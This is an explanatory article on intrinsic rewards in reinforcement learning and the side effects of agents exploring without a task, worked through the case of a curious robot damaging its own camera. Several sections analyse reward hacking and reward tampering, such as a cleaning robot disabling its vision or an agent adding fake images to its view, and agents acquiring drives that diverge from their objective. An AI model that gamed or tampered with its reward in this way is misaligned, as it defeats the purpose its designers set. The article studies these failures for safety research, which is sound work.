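# Side effects of agents that set their own goals, including damage to their own sensors

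## How an agent learns without an external reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent may be a robot, a character in a video game or a program at a terminal. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Normally the designer supplies a reward that represents a task, such as points in a game or closeness to a target. Researchers call this an extrinsic reward. The agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own experience, for instance from how poorly it predicted what it just observed. Since the early 1990s researchers have used intrinsic rewards to make agents explore, with or without a task.

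An agent without a task may do things its designers did not foresee. The standard example is a robot that damages its own camera because the broken camera produces images it has never seen before. Whether a robot would do this depends on exactly what its reward measures and how far ahead it plans.

### States, observations and rewards

In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) built a robot in a physics simulator. It has two independently driven wheels, a two-jointed arm, 16 touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera.

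The state is the complete condition of the robot and the room at one moment, including facts that no sensor registers, such as what lies behind a box. The observation is the part that reaches the robot as a camera image, touch readings and joint angles. An action is one setting of the wheel and joint speeds. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. Learning means changing that rule. The difference between state and observation matters for sensor damage because a cracked lens changes every later image, even though the objects in the room stay where they were.

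The agent does not maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the expected value of a weighted sum,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

in which the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. With γ = 0.999, the same is true of a reward 1,000 steps away. The discount factor therefore sets a rough horizon, meaning the number of future steps that the agent takes into account when it chooses an action. A designer can also cut the sum off: each trial of the simulated robot lasts at most 30 steps.

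How far ahead an agent counts rewards affects how much it explores. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward for novelty and no access to the score. Agents with a discount factor of γ = 0.999, which gives more weight to distant rewards, found more rooms than agents with γ = 0.99. Agents also explored more when the sum of rewards included those received after a lost game.

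### Why designers leave out the extrinsic reward

Rewards are hard to write. Suppose a robot should fetch a cup. If it earns a reward only on success, it has almost nothing to learn from, because a robot that moves at random rarely fetches a cup. Rewarding progress towards the cup would give it more to learn from, but Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) point out in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that a proper measure of progress requires the shortest path to the goal, and computing that path already means solving the navigation problem. They add that hand-built rewards need expert knowledge and often contain unexpected errors.

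People could judge a robot's behaviour to provide the reward, but their time is expensive. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues note in *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018) that in many practical settings interaction with the environment is essentially free, while evaluating the reward takes human feedback. This is roughly true of a simulator, but practice wears down a physical robot and can break it.

The other reason is that an agent can reuse what it learns. A robot that has learned to drive to the door can use that skill to fetch a cup, deliver a parcel or leave the room, whereas a robot trained for one task often has to start again when the task changes. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It crossed a significant part of the level, and what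 it learned there helped it explore later levels faster than an agent that started from scratch.

These two reasons lead to a two-phase scheme, which *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) describes in a simple form. In the first phase, the agent interacts with its environment for M steps without any reward function from the designer. In the second, the designer specifies a task through a reward function, and the agent has N steps to solve it, where N is much smaller than M.

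An agent can carry learning from the reward-free phase into a later task in several ways. Eysenbach and colleagues pick the skill that scores best on that task and continue training from there. This sped up learning on three simulated walking and hopping bodies, though their comparison leaves out the steps taken in the reward-free phase, on the assumption that those steps are free or that many tasks will benefit from them. Another option is a controller that chooses whole skills, such as "go to the door", instead of motor commands. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) describes two recent methods that work this way, METRA and Contrastive Successor Features.

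Many systems add the two rewards instead of keeping them separate, using r = rᵉ + βrⁱ, where rᵉ is extrinsic, rⁱ is intrinsic and β sets the balance. For example, the robot of Tinker and colleagues receives an extrinsic reward for obeying commands such as "push red pillar left" and an intrinsic one for curiosity. After training on 60 of the 180 possible commands, it carried out 85.1% of the others, compared with 41% for a robot trained without curiosity. With twice as much training, the robot without curiosity reached 80.8%, so curiosity seems mainly to have made learning faster.

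### Rewards that an agent can compute for itself

An extrinsic reward is a fixed function of what happens in the environment. An intrinsic reward generally also depends on what the agent has already experienced, so the same event may produce a large reward at first and a small one later. Many intrinsic rewards rely on a forward model, a network that predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. The agent continually trains this network on its own experience.

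The prediction-error reward is

r = ‖oₜ₊₁ − ôₜ₊₁‖²

that is, the squared distance between the observation that arrived (oₜ₊₁) and the one that the forward model predicted (ôₜ₊₁). The robot earns it by knocking over a tower of blocks whose fall it cannot yet predict, and earns less from each further tower. Pathak and colleagues found raw images unsuitable for this comparison, because the exact pixels of, say, leaves in a breeze remain unpredictable forever. They compare features of the images instead. To obtain the features they train a network to infer, from two successive images, which action the agent took in between, and details that do not help with this inference tend to drop out. Random noise can still attract such an agent if its own actions produce the noise.

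A reward for rarity has the form

r = 1/√N(s′)

where N(s′) counts the agent's visits to the state s′ it has just reached, so seldom-visited states earn more. Counting breaks down with camera images, since almost no image ever occurs twice. Random network distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, gets around this with two networks that both receive the current image. One has random weights that never change, and it turns the image into an arbitrary list of numbers, f(o). The agent trains the other network to reproduce these numbers on the images it has seen. The reward is the remaining error, ‖f̂(o) − f(o)‖².

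This error is small for images similar to those in the training data and large for unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They trained the second network mostly on zeros, and its error on another digit fell as they added examples of that digit. Since the first network always produces the same output for the same image, a coin toss does not keep the error high as it does for a forward model. With this reward and no game score, their agents consistently found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge.

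Information gain takes the agent's beliefs as its subject:

r = KL( p(φ | h, s, a, s′) ‖ p(φ | h) )

Here φ is the forward model's parameters, h is the agent's history, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The reward, called information gain, is the amount by which the latest step, from state s through action a to state s′, changed the agent's beliefs about how its environment works. An agent cannot maintain exact beliefs about all the weights of a large network, so designers approximate, commonly by training several forward models at once and rewarding the agent where their predictions disagree. Aubret and colleagues judged in 2022 that information gain was powerful in theory but hard to estimate efficiently in difficult tasks. Tinker and colleagues use a related reward, the divergence between the robot's estimate of the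 hidden situation after an observation and its estimate before.

Learning progress is cheaper to define:

r = ε(old model) − ε(new model)

where ε is the prediction error, so the agent earns reward when its forward model has improved. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, take the logarithm of the squared error for ε and train a second network to estimate what the error would have been before the latest update. They prove, for an idealised version of this reward, that it is never smaller than a constant multiple of the information gain and that under certain conditions it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The analysis assumes Gaussian noise that is independent from one observation to the next. Hou and colleagues concede that they cannot easily say how robust the theorem is without that assumption, and rely on experiments there.

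The remaining two rewards use mutual information. I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Empowerment is

r = I(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁ ; oₜ₊ₖ)

or how much the agent's next k actions determine what it senses afterwards. A robot in the middle of an open floor has high empowerment, and a robot wedged in a corner has little. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, distinguish an older version of the idea, which amounts to "keep your options open", from a later one in which the agent actually uses its options.

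Skill discovery rewards the agent for learning many distinguishable behaviours. The quantity to maximise is I(S; Z), the mutual information between the states the agent visits and a label z that names the skill it is executing. The method of Eysenbach and colleagues, known as DIAYN after the title of their paper, works as follows. At the start of each episode the agent draws a label at random, say one of ten, and follows that skill to the end. A second network, the discriminator, estimates from each visited state which label the agent drew. The agent then receives

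r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing the label and q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct one. With ten skills, a state that says nothing about the skill earns 0, and a state that gives it away completely earns log 10, about 2.3. Skills therefore spread out into different states. The full objective also rewards randomness in the actions,

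H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term asks for an even spread of labels, the second for states that reveal the label, and the third for skills that remain recognisable even though the agent acts as randomly as it can. In simulation this produced running, hopping and flips, and also falling over.

An agent can maximize I(S; Z) without making large or useful changes. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) points out that the quantity stays the same under any reversible rescaling of the states, so small differences between states can satisfy the objective as well as large ones. On a simulated robot arm, DIAYN learned to move the gripper but ignored the object on the table. Park and colleagues changed the objective to favour transitions that the current skills rarely produce, and their robot began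 to push the object around.

### Agents that choose their own goals

A designer can also let the agent set its own goals. For the robot, a goal g might be "the red block is next to the door". In the usual design, the policy takes the goal as an additional input, π(a | s, g), and the agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Because the agent computes this reward itself, it can also learn from failures. If it tried to move the block to the door but left it by the window, it can relabel the attempt as a successful delivery to the window.

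The difficulty lies in choosing the goals, since a goal that is too easy teaches nothing and the agent never succeeds at one that is too hard. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, defines difficulty as

d(g) = 1 − (success rate on g in the last K episodes)

after some earlier episodes in which the agent can practise. Before each round of training, a separate goal-search policy roams the environment and earns reward for finding states that look difficult. The system then draws a goal at random from those whose predicted difficulty lies between a lower and an upper bound. Pappalardo does not show the goal to the main policy, which has to discover it from the reward, because a later task may come without a usable description. In small grid worlds, agents with this preparation did better on new tasks than agents that learned from scratch or prepared with DIAYN.

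Pappalardo still has to decide which features of a state can be a goal. The default is the number of each kind of object in the grid, and an alternative is the exact layout together with the agent's position. Either choice builds in the designer's view of which behaviours are worth mastering.

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that selects its goals by learning progress. The agent is a language model that acts in a text-based world, and its goals are sentences. It estimates its current chance C of achieving each goal, compares this with an earlier estimate, and practises most where |C(now) − C(earlier)| is large. Because it uses the absolute value, the agent also returns to goals it has begun to forget. Practice on one goal also updates the estimates for goals with similar meanings. The agent mastered all the goals in the test world with this method, whereas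 earlier methods failed unless experts had sorted the goals into groups beforehand.

### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Learning progress, information gain and self-generated goals all drive recent systems, including those of Hou, Tinker, Pappalardo and their colleagues. Researchers still use prediction error and random network distillation, though Hou and colleagues treat them as the established methods to beat. Work on skill discovery also continues, and *COLLIE* (2026) is part of a line of research that adds prior knowledge to avoid unnecessary exploration. Empowerment now seems to be used mostly within skill discovery, where it justifies the reward.

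Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that current language-model agents do not explore curiously. An agent's weights stay fixed while it works, so sampling or searching through more answers varies its behaviour without improving any model of the environment. They would reserve the word "curiosity" for systems that predict how the environment responds, improve those predictions through interaction, choose actions to improve them and retain what they have learned.

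*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is hard to fit into this view. Thirteen coding agents each spent thirty hours on a simulated island. They had a file that described them as curious and easily bored, but no task or reward. The agents invented activities, ran experiments and wrote down what they found. On four later tasks they generally did better than inexperienced agents, and deleting their notes on a technique made them worse at the task that needed it. What they learned was stored in text files, which the definition of Amayuelas and colleagues permits. It is harder to establish whether the agents chose actions for what they expected to learn, because any such computation would happen inside the language model. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in such systems, and leave open whether it exists.

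## What counts as a side effect when no task was given

The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over if that is the quickest way. The designer could subtract reward for a broken vase, but nobody can list everything in a room that a robot could ruin. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designer wanted the robot to move the box within common-sense limits on what it does to the room. In *Measuring and Avoiding Side Effects Using Relative Reachability*, Krakovna (2018) defines a side effect as a disruption of the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. Breaking the vase is unnecessary because the robot could have gone around it.

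When a robot has a task, such as delivering a box, its route can be compared with a less disruptive one. A robot that trains without a task allows no such comparison. If a side effect is a disruption unnecessary to the objective, and "objective" means a task, then every disruption counts, including the push that teaches the robot how blocks slide. If "objective" means the intrinsic reward, the definition leaves out too much. A robot rewarded for prediction error can earn reward by breaking a vase, because it cannot yet predict where the pieces will land, so the breakage serves the objective and does not count as a side effect.

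Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide the reward that a designer ought to write into a task component and an environment component, which covers how the agent should behave whatever its task is. Without a task, only the environment component remains, and it is the harder one to write because it has to cover everything that should stay as it is. A designer might base it on what people would object to, what later tasks require, or what nobody can undo. Four cases help to compare these options: a robot breaks a vase, rearranges the furniture in a room, scratches the lens of its own camera, or parks in front of a screen of static and harms nothing.

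### Changes the designer would object to

The most direct fix is to count a change as a side effect if the designer, when asked, would object to it. The vase and the lens both qualify. Whether moving furniture counts depends on the setting. The designer wants the robot to move things in a laboratory pen full of blocks, but moving things in someone's dining room is a nuisance. The designer may also object to the robot in front of the static because it is wasting its training time, but that robot has changed nothing. The objection must therefore be to a change the agent caused, or every failure to learn would count as a side effect.

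However, the agent cannot work out what the designer would say. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, point out that a robot may observe the scratch it made on a wall without knowing that the scratch is undesirable. Asking people takes up the time that reward-free training was supposed to save. Side effects can also affect people other than the designer. Amodei and colleagues treat side effects as a proxy for harm to the interests of others, and remark that "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." A sensible version of this repair would have the designer object on behalf of whoever is affected, such as the vase's owner.

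### Changes that make later tasks harder

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) observe that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. A robot that has broken a vase cannot later put flowers in it. This reasoning suits reward-free training well, since the main purpose of that training is to prepare the agent for later tasks.

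The test also measures how bad a side effect is. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) describes a housekeeping agent that should clean a dining room without radically rearranging the furniture. If the agent rearranges it, someone can still lay the table after moving the chairs back, so the loss is small. The vase matters only for tasks that involve it. A scratched lens hampers every later task that depends on sight, which probably makes it the worst of the four cases by this test.

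The robot that watched static will also do badly on later tasks, because it has learned nothing. Whether this counts as a side effect depends on whose performance the designer measures. Krakovna and colleagues measure how well the best possible policy could do from the current state. The room and the robot are intact, so the best policy could still do as well as before. Measuring the trained robot's own performance would count every inefficient method of exploration as a source of side effects. It could also miss real damage, because a robot that breaks one vase may learn to handle the others carefully and do better later.

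What counts as a side effect also depends on the list of tasks. If no later task involves an heirloom, the agent can break it without penalty, however much its owner values it.

### Changes that nobody can undo

Judging effects by whether they can be reversed seems to require less knowledge of what people want. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, singles out effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) also favours agents that prefer reversible actions, because irreversible ones leave people with fewer options. By this test, the broken vase counts as a side effect, but the furniture and the static don't.

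The scratched lens is harder to classify. The robot cannot repair it, but a technician can replace it. Saisubramanian and colleagues call an effect reversible if either the agent or outside help can undo it, so marks on a wall are reversible because someone can repaint the wall. The scratch is also reversible by that rule, but if nobody visits the robot during training, every later image it receives will show the scratch.

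A plain test of reversibility also doesn't account for the size of an effect. Krakovna and colleagues note that breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire would count the same under such a test. They showed this problem in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer path and push it aside. Neither path lets the agent return to the exact starting state. An agent with an extra reward for being able to return lost that reward on both paths, so it took the shorter one and pushed the box into the corner. An agent with an extra reward for keeping later tasks possible pushed the box aside.

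Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, questions whether reversibility is independent of human preferences. In his example, a robot's fastest route runs through a shallow pool, and on the way it would kick over a bucket of water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If people care only about the amount of water, refilling the bucket from the pool undoes the spill. If an industrial process needs that exact balance, undoing the spill takes a lot of work. If the water comes from the last bath of someone's late husband, nothing can undo it. Turner, who works on impact measures, replied that the robot runs no real risk by leaving the bucket alone. Armstrong answered that almost every action does irreparable harm by some standard, so a robot that avoids all such harm can do nothing.

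Krakovna took a middle position in the same discussion, arguing that a measure of side effects may draw on human preferences as long as it needs less information about them than learning human values in full would. Armstrong agreed. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that a useful measure probably can't ignore values entirely.

A side effect is a change the agent causes, in the world or in its own body, that the designer did not ask for and would object to. The designer's judgement is hard to remove from this definition. Effects on later tasks and irreversibility are reasons to object, and a program can estimate them more easily than it can estimate whether the designer would object. Sensor damage is a lasting change to a sensor that makes its readings less informative about the world. It is usually a side effect, though a designer who is testing disposable cameras might not object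 to it.

### Seven properties of a side effect

Side effects also differ in ways that affect how to remedy them. Saisubramanian and colleagues classify them by seven properties, and the example of the scratched lens shows how well their classification applies to an agent without a task.

| Property | Possible values | A lens that the robot scratched |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Usually only costly, but dangerous if the robot works near people |
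| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Reversible with a new lens, irreversible for the robot alone |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable while doing the task | Undefined without a task |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Perhaps a single event, with effects on every later image |
| Stochasticity | Certain or merely probable under given conditions | Probable: the same knock may or may not leave a scratch |
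| Observability | Full, partial or none | Partial: the images change, but the robot may not identify the cause |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or leaves it possible | Undefined during training, though it may prevent later tasks |

Avoidability and exclusivity presuppose a task. Observability becomes harder to judge, because the camera that would normally reveal damage is itself the damaged object.

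### Which failure is a self-broken camera?

"Side effect" describes an outcome, and three related terms describe how such an outcome can come about. When an agent breaks its own camera, any of the three can apply.

One possible cause is a badly specified reward. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and therefore disables its own vision. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfies the reward as written but defeats its purpose. In the vase example, the reward just leaves something out. A curious robot that breaks its camera can show both faults. If the designer chose a novelty reward so that the robot would learn about the room, breaking the camera is reward hacking because it produces novelty without that learning. The reward also leaves out the damage to the lens. The two faults can occur separately. The robot in front of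 the static exploits its reward without damaging anything. A robot that learns how glass breaks by smashing a vase has used its reward as intended, but it has still destroyed the vase.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines tampering more narrowly, as improper influence on the process that produces the reward. An agent might alter the program that computes the reward. Ordinary learning already alters how an intrinsic reward is computed, so in that case only interference beyond the intended learning would count. An agent might instead corrupt the program's input by changing how observations relate to the relevant facts, beyond the intended range. Turning a camera stays within that range, but adding false images to its view does not. In a grid world the paper describes, the agent can add fake diamonds to its view,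 much like taping pictures to a camera lens.

When a robot breaks its own camera, the damage resembles input tampering, since the same room now produces different images. The comparison is imperfect because Everitt and colleagues define the problem relative to an intended task, which the agent neglects in favour of tampering. For a robot without a task, the nearest substitute is the learning its designer hoped for. Everitt and colleagues also identify a restraint on tampering. An agent that chooses its actions from the same observations that feed its reward may need those observations to stay informative.

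The remaining possibility is an accident caused by ignorance. Lindner and colleagues test for this by asking whether the damage would still occur if the agent had the best possible policy for its reward. If a robot cracks its lens on a wall because it has not yet learned how slowly it brakes, a better policy for the same reward might prevent the crack. Krakovna and colleagues treat such cases as a problem of learning, and reserve "side effects" for damage that the reward encourages. Saisubramanian and colleagues use the term more broadly, and their examples include self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls on the road because they lacked the knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds away.

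Intrinsic rewards make the test of Lindner and colleagues harder to apply. An agent that rewards itself for information gain earns nothing once it has nothing left to learn, so its best policy must be defined by what it has learned so far. Under that definition, a robot that hits its lens to find out what happens acts both from ignorance and because of its reward. *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (2023) mentions only that an agent might be unaware of dangers during pure exploration and harm itself or other agents. That explanation is incomplete if the reward makes unfamiliar dangers attractive.

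### From the designer's wishes to the agent's own incentives

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) helps explain why an intrinsic reward leaves so much room for these failures. The paper discusses open-ended search, in which a system keeps producing new and varied results without a fixed target, and distinguishes three levels. The ideal objective is what the designer has in mind, including the unstated wish that nothing terrible happens. The explicit incentive is what the algorithm optimises. The agent's incentives are what the resulting agent has come to pursue.

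Their example is biological evolution, which they treat as if its ideal objective were to produce beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was survival and reproduction. Humans acquired hunger and sexual desire, which served reproduction in the ancestral environment. Hunger now leads to obesity, and sexual desire coexists with birth control.

When a robot is rewarded for delivering a cup, the explicit incentive is close to what the designer wants. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the incentive in open-ended search as a speculative hypothesis about which forces will produce the desired results. A novelty reward fits that description. The designer wants a robot that will be useful later and has broken nothing valuable, but rewards it for finding surprising images, in the hope that surprise leads to exploration, exploration to knowledge, and knowledge to useful skills. Static and a broken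 camera both interrupt this chain at the start, because they provide surprise without useful knowledge. Smashing the vase doesn't interrupt the chain, but it breaks something valuable, which the designer wanted to avoid and the reward didn't account for.

Damage can also arise at the third level, from the incentive the agent acquires in training. Suppose that new places nearly always had flickering light during training, and the robot acquired a tendency to seek flicker. In a house with a faulty lamp, it might keep damaging the wiring because of this tendency, long after the lamp had stopped being novel and the reward had stopped favouring the behaviour. Ecoffet and colleagues call this a failure of robustness, and they call a mismatch between the ideal objective and the explicit incentive a failure of specification.

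Ecoffet and colleagues do not regard every divergence from an explicit incentive as a failure. Humans can reason about their inherited desires and pursue justice, love or knowledge instead of having as many descendants as possible. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth came from going beyond evolution's explicit incentive in this way. Agents that go beyond their own incentives may therefore be desirable too, which puts open-ended search in tension with AI safety's usual aim of tying an agent closely to a specified objective.

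Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, treat the same divergence as a hazard. They use the same evolutionary analogy, with a taste for sugar as the example, to show how a system can develop drives that depart from the incentives its designers built in. Because the system keeps changing, a check that finds it acceptable today may not hold for what it produces later. They recognise that safety, when it means staying close to a set objective, is hard to apply where there is none. They instead propose estimating the expected harm of each future product and requiring that harm to stay below a threshold. Someone still has to decide what counts as harm, so the method still depends on the designer's judgement. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), which supports the open-ended approach, also calls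 for safety and open-endedness to advance together.

The evolutionary argument doesn't show that other agents are likely to diverge from their explicit incentives in a good direction. Ecoffet and colleagues assign evolution an ideal objective that humans already endorse, so human divergence looks good because it moved towards that objective. They acknowledge that much may depend on disputed questions, such as whether there are objective moral truths on which capable agents would converge. For a curious robot, a good divergence is at least easy to describe. The robot would come to protect its camera even when breaking it would earn more reward, which is what its designer would want.

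## Why a reward for novelty can favour breaking a sensor

A robot that earns reward for surprising images may gain by breaking its camera, because static from a damaged sensor never stops being surprising. The argument has five premises:

- The agent computes its reward from what its sensors register.
- The agent's actions can damage a sensor.
- The damaged sensor's readings score higher than the intact sensor's.
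- The agent can discover this through experience, or predict it.
- Nothing in the reward counts against the damage.

If any of these fails, the robot has no incentive to break the camera, though it may still do so by accident.

### What can defeat each premise

A physical robot has to compute its reward mostly from its sensors. In a simulator, the designer can instead measure novelty from the program's own record of the robot's position, which static on the camera does not change. On a physical robot, wheel rotations can provide a rough substitute for that record. Adding a second camera to the reward does not help by itself, because static from the broken camera still adds to the total.

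The argument assumes that the agent can damage its own sensor. In a typical simulator it can't, because the camera is only a viewpoint from which the program draws an image. Researchers who want vulnerable sensors have to program the vulnerability in. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) suggests hiding parts of the observation, or lowering a sensor's precision as damage accumulates. On a physical robot, a recessed lens or a weak arm may be enough to prevent the damage. A software agent would need write access to its own input, a case that theorists have studied in idealised agents.

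When the reward for novelty is based on prediction error, damage to a sensor raises it for long only if the fault keeps producing fresh variation, as a loose cable can. Much ordinary damage lowers the reward. A smear or a blur removes detail and makes images easier to predict, and a dead camera always returns the same black image.

**The agent can find out how much reward the damage brings.** An agent that learns by trial and error has to try an action before it can learn how much reward the action brings, and a robot with one camera can break it only once. The agent can still learn from experience if a simulator restores the camera at the start of every trial, if many robots share what they learn, or if a technician keeps replacing the part. Otherwise it has to predict how much a broken camera would surprise it. *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* points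 out that most popular methods for learning without a task reward do not model how their intrinsic reward fades as states become familiar. An agent could therefore overestimate or underestimate the reward from breaking its camera. For example, a robot that received a large reward the first time something covered its lens might expect a permanently black image to keep producing rewards that large.

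A reward for novelty includes no separate penalty for damage, but the reward may itself deter some kinds of damage. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded game-playing agents only for prediction error and removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so the agents treated death like any other event. They still avoided dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict well. A sensor fault that produced a black image would deter a curious robot in the same way, but one that produced unpredictable static would not.

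A designer can also add an intrinsic penalty for damage. *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (2026) combines such a penalty with a sense of damage and a memory of it. Working life rose for two-thirds of the bodies tested and fell for none, while output rose for 77% and fell for 23%. One body gained 4.4 years of working life, almost all of it from the memory. The paper finds that such protection is worthwhile where threats are unpredictable, avoidable and unforgiving. A cracked lens fits that description fairly well, but the robot would need a way to sense the crack without relying on the camera.

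### An illustration with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. An intact camera gives the robot 1 unpredictable bit per step, of which 0.2 bits are learnable because they reveal something lasting about the room, and 0.8 bits are noise. A broken camera gives either 8 bits of static at every step or only a black image. The two are equally likely, and which one this camera would give is already fixed, but the robot does not know it. The robot knows all the other numbers and has one chance to break the camera, at the start.

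| What the robot seeks | 3 steps, camera kept | 3 steps, camera broken | 100 steps, camera kept | 100 steps, camera broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | 3 | 12 | 100 | 400 |
| Information | 0.6 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Predictability | −3 | −12 | −100 | −400 |

The entries are expected totals in bits. For unpredictability and predictability they leave out the small surprise of seeing which fault appears.

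A robot that seeks unpredictability expects about 4 bits per step from a broken camera, which is equally likely to show static (8 bits) or a black image (0 bits). It expects 1 bit per step from an intact camera. It therefore breaks the camera however far ahead it looks, because the gain recurs at every step. It would do so even if static were much less likely than a black image, as long as the chance of static exceeded one in eight.

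An agent that seeks information gains 1 bit, once, from breaking the camera, because it learns which fault the camera has. The static that may follow has 8 bits of surprise per step, but the agent learns nothing from it. With the camera intact, the agent learns 0.2 bits per step from the room. It therefore breaks the camera if it has only 3 steps, in which it would learn 0.6 bits from the room, but keeps it intact if it has 100 steps, in which it would learn 20. The two choices are equal at 5 steps. With a discount factor γ instead of a fixed number of steps, the intact camera is worth 0.2/(1 − γ) bits, which exceeds 1 whenever γ is above 0.8.

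The result is less reassuring if the robot may break the camera at any time, because the designer can then end up with a well-trained robot that cannot see. If the robot counts rewards only up to step 100, its best plan is to look around for 99 steps and break the camera on the last, for a total of 20.8 bits. With a discount factor above 0.8 and no final step, it postpones the break for as long as the room keeps yielding 0.2 bits per step. But the robot eventually has little left to learn from a room of fixed objects. With γ = 0.99, postponing the break by one step reduces the value of the one bit it expects to gain from the break by 1%, so if the yield declines steadily, the robot breaks the camera once the view is worth less than 0.01 bits per step.

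An agent that seeks predictability prefers the black image because it contains no surprises. If damaging the camera were equally likely to produce a black image or static, the agent would still leave it alone, because static would be much worse than the ordinary view. It would damage the camera only if the chance of a black image exceeded seven in eight. If it could get the same result by facing a blank wall, it would not need to damage anything.

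*Information is Power* (2021) avoids this attraction to blank images by rewarding the agent for reducing uncertainty in its beliefs about the underlying situation, instead of in the image. An agent facing a wall does not know what is happening behind itself, so it has a reason to turn round and look. The same reward should discourage a black image, at least while the agent's model still represents the objects that the camera can no longer see.

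### How other intrinsic rewards treat the camera

A reward for rarity depends on what the agent counts. If it counts exact images, it earns the full reward of 1 at every step from static, because no pattern recurs. A black image earns it 1/√n on the nth appearance, for a total of about 19 over 100 steps. An intact camera rarely repeats an image exactly either, so designers usually count something coarser. If that coarser description includes the condition of the camera, breaking the camera makes every part of the room count as new again.

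Random network distillation rewards images unlike those the agent has trained on, so the first black image or burst of static scores highly. Further black images soon score nothing. How fast the reward for static falls depends on how well the predictor network generalises from one random pattern to the next.

A reward for learning progress behaves much like a reward for information gain here. The forward model improves until it learns that mid-grey is the best guess for static, and then the reward stops. An agent that sets its own goals might choose "make the image go black". A method that prefers goals of intermediate difficulty would soon drop this goal because the agent would succeed at every attempt, but by then the agent would have broken the camera.

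*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves results about a similar choice. The paper describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display off. Play keeps the display running, with digits and colours that vary partly at random according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. The display in play mode therefore offers variety but nothing to learn, much like a camera full of static.

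Viteri and colleagues then worked out which mode the best possible policy for each reward would choose:

- Two rewards for unpredictable observations always favour play, for every discount factor between 0 and 1.
- A count-based reward favours play whenever the agent adds up its rewards over 64 steps or more.
- Discounted information gain always favours inspection.

The last result does not hold if the agent adds up information gain forever without discounting. Every policy then earns exactly 2 bits, so the agent has no reason to prefer inspection. Waiting for the alarm eventually yields as much information on average as asking about it at the start. With a broken camera, however, waiting does not recover what the robot can no longer see.

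Viteri and colleagues also found that some rewards for changes in belief can favour learning less. In their second example, the agent can either learn four unknown bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain favours learning all four. Two other rewards, which measure how far the agent's beliefs move at each step, favour learning only three, because several small movements can add up to more than one large one. If a designer replaces information gain with a more convenient measure of belief change, some of the protection it offers may therefore be lost.

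These are proofs about ideal policies in small, fully specified worlds. No sensor is damaged in them, and they do not show what a trained agent would do.

### Empowerment usually protects sensors

Empowerment is the reward that gives a robot the clearest reason to keep its camera intact, because it depends on how much the robot's actions determine what it senses. If the robot's actions can produce four images that it can reliably tell apart, its empowerment is 2 bits. If the camera breaks, empowerment falls to zero, whether the camera returns static or black, because the robot's actions no longer affect the image.

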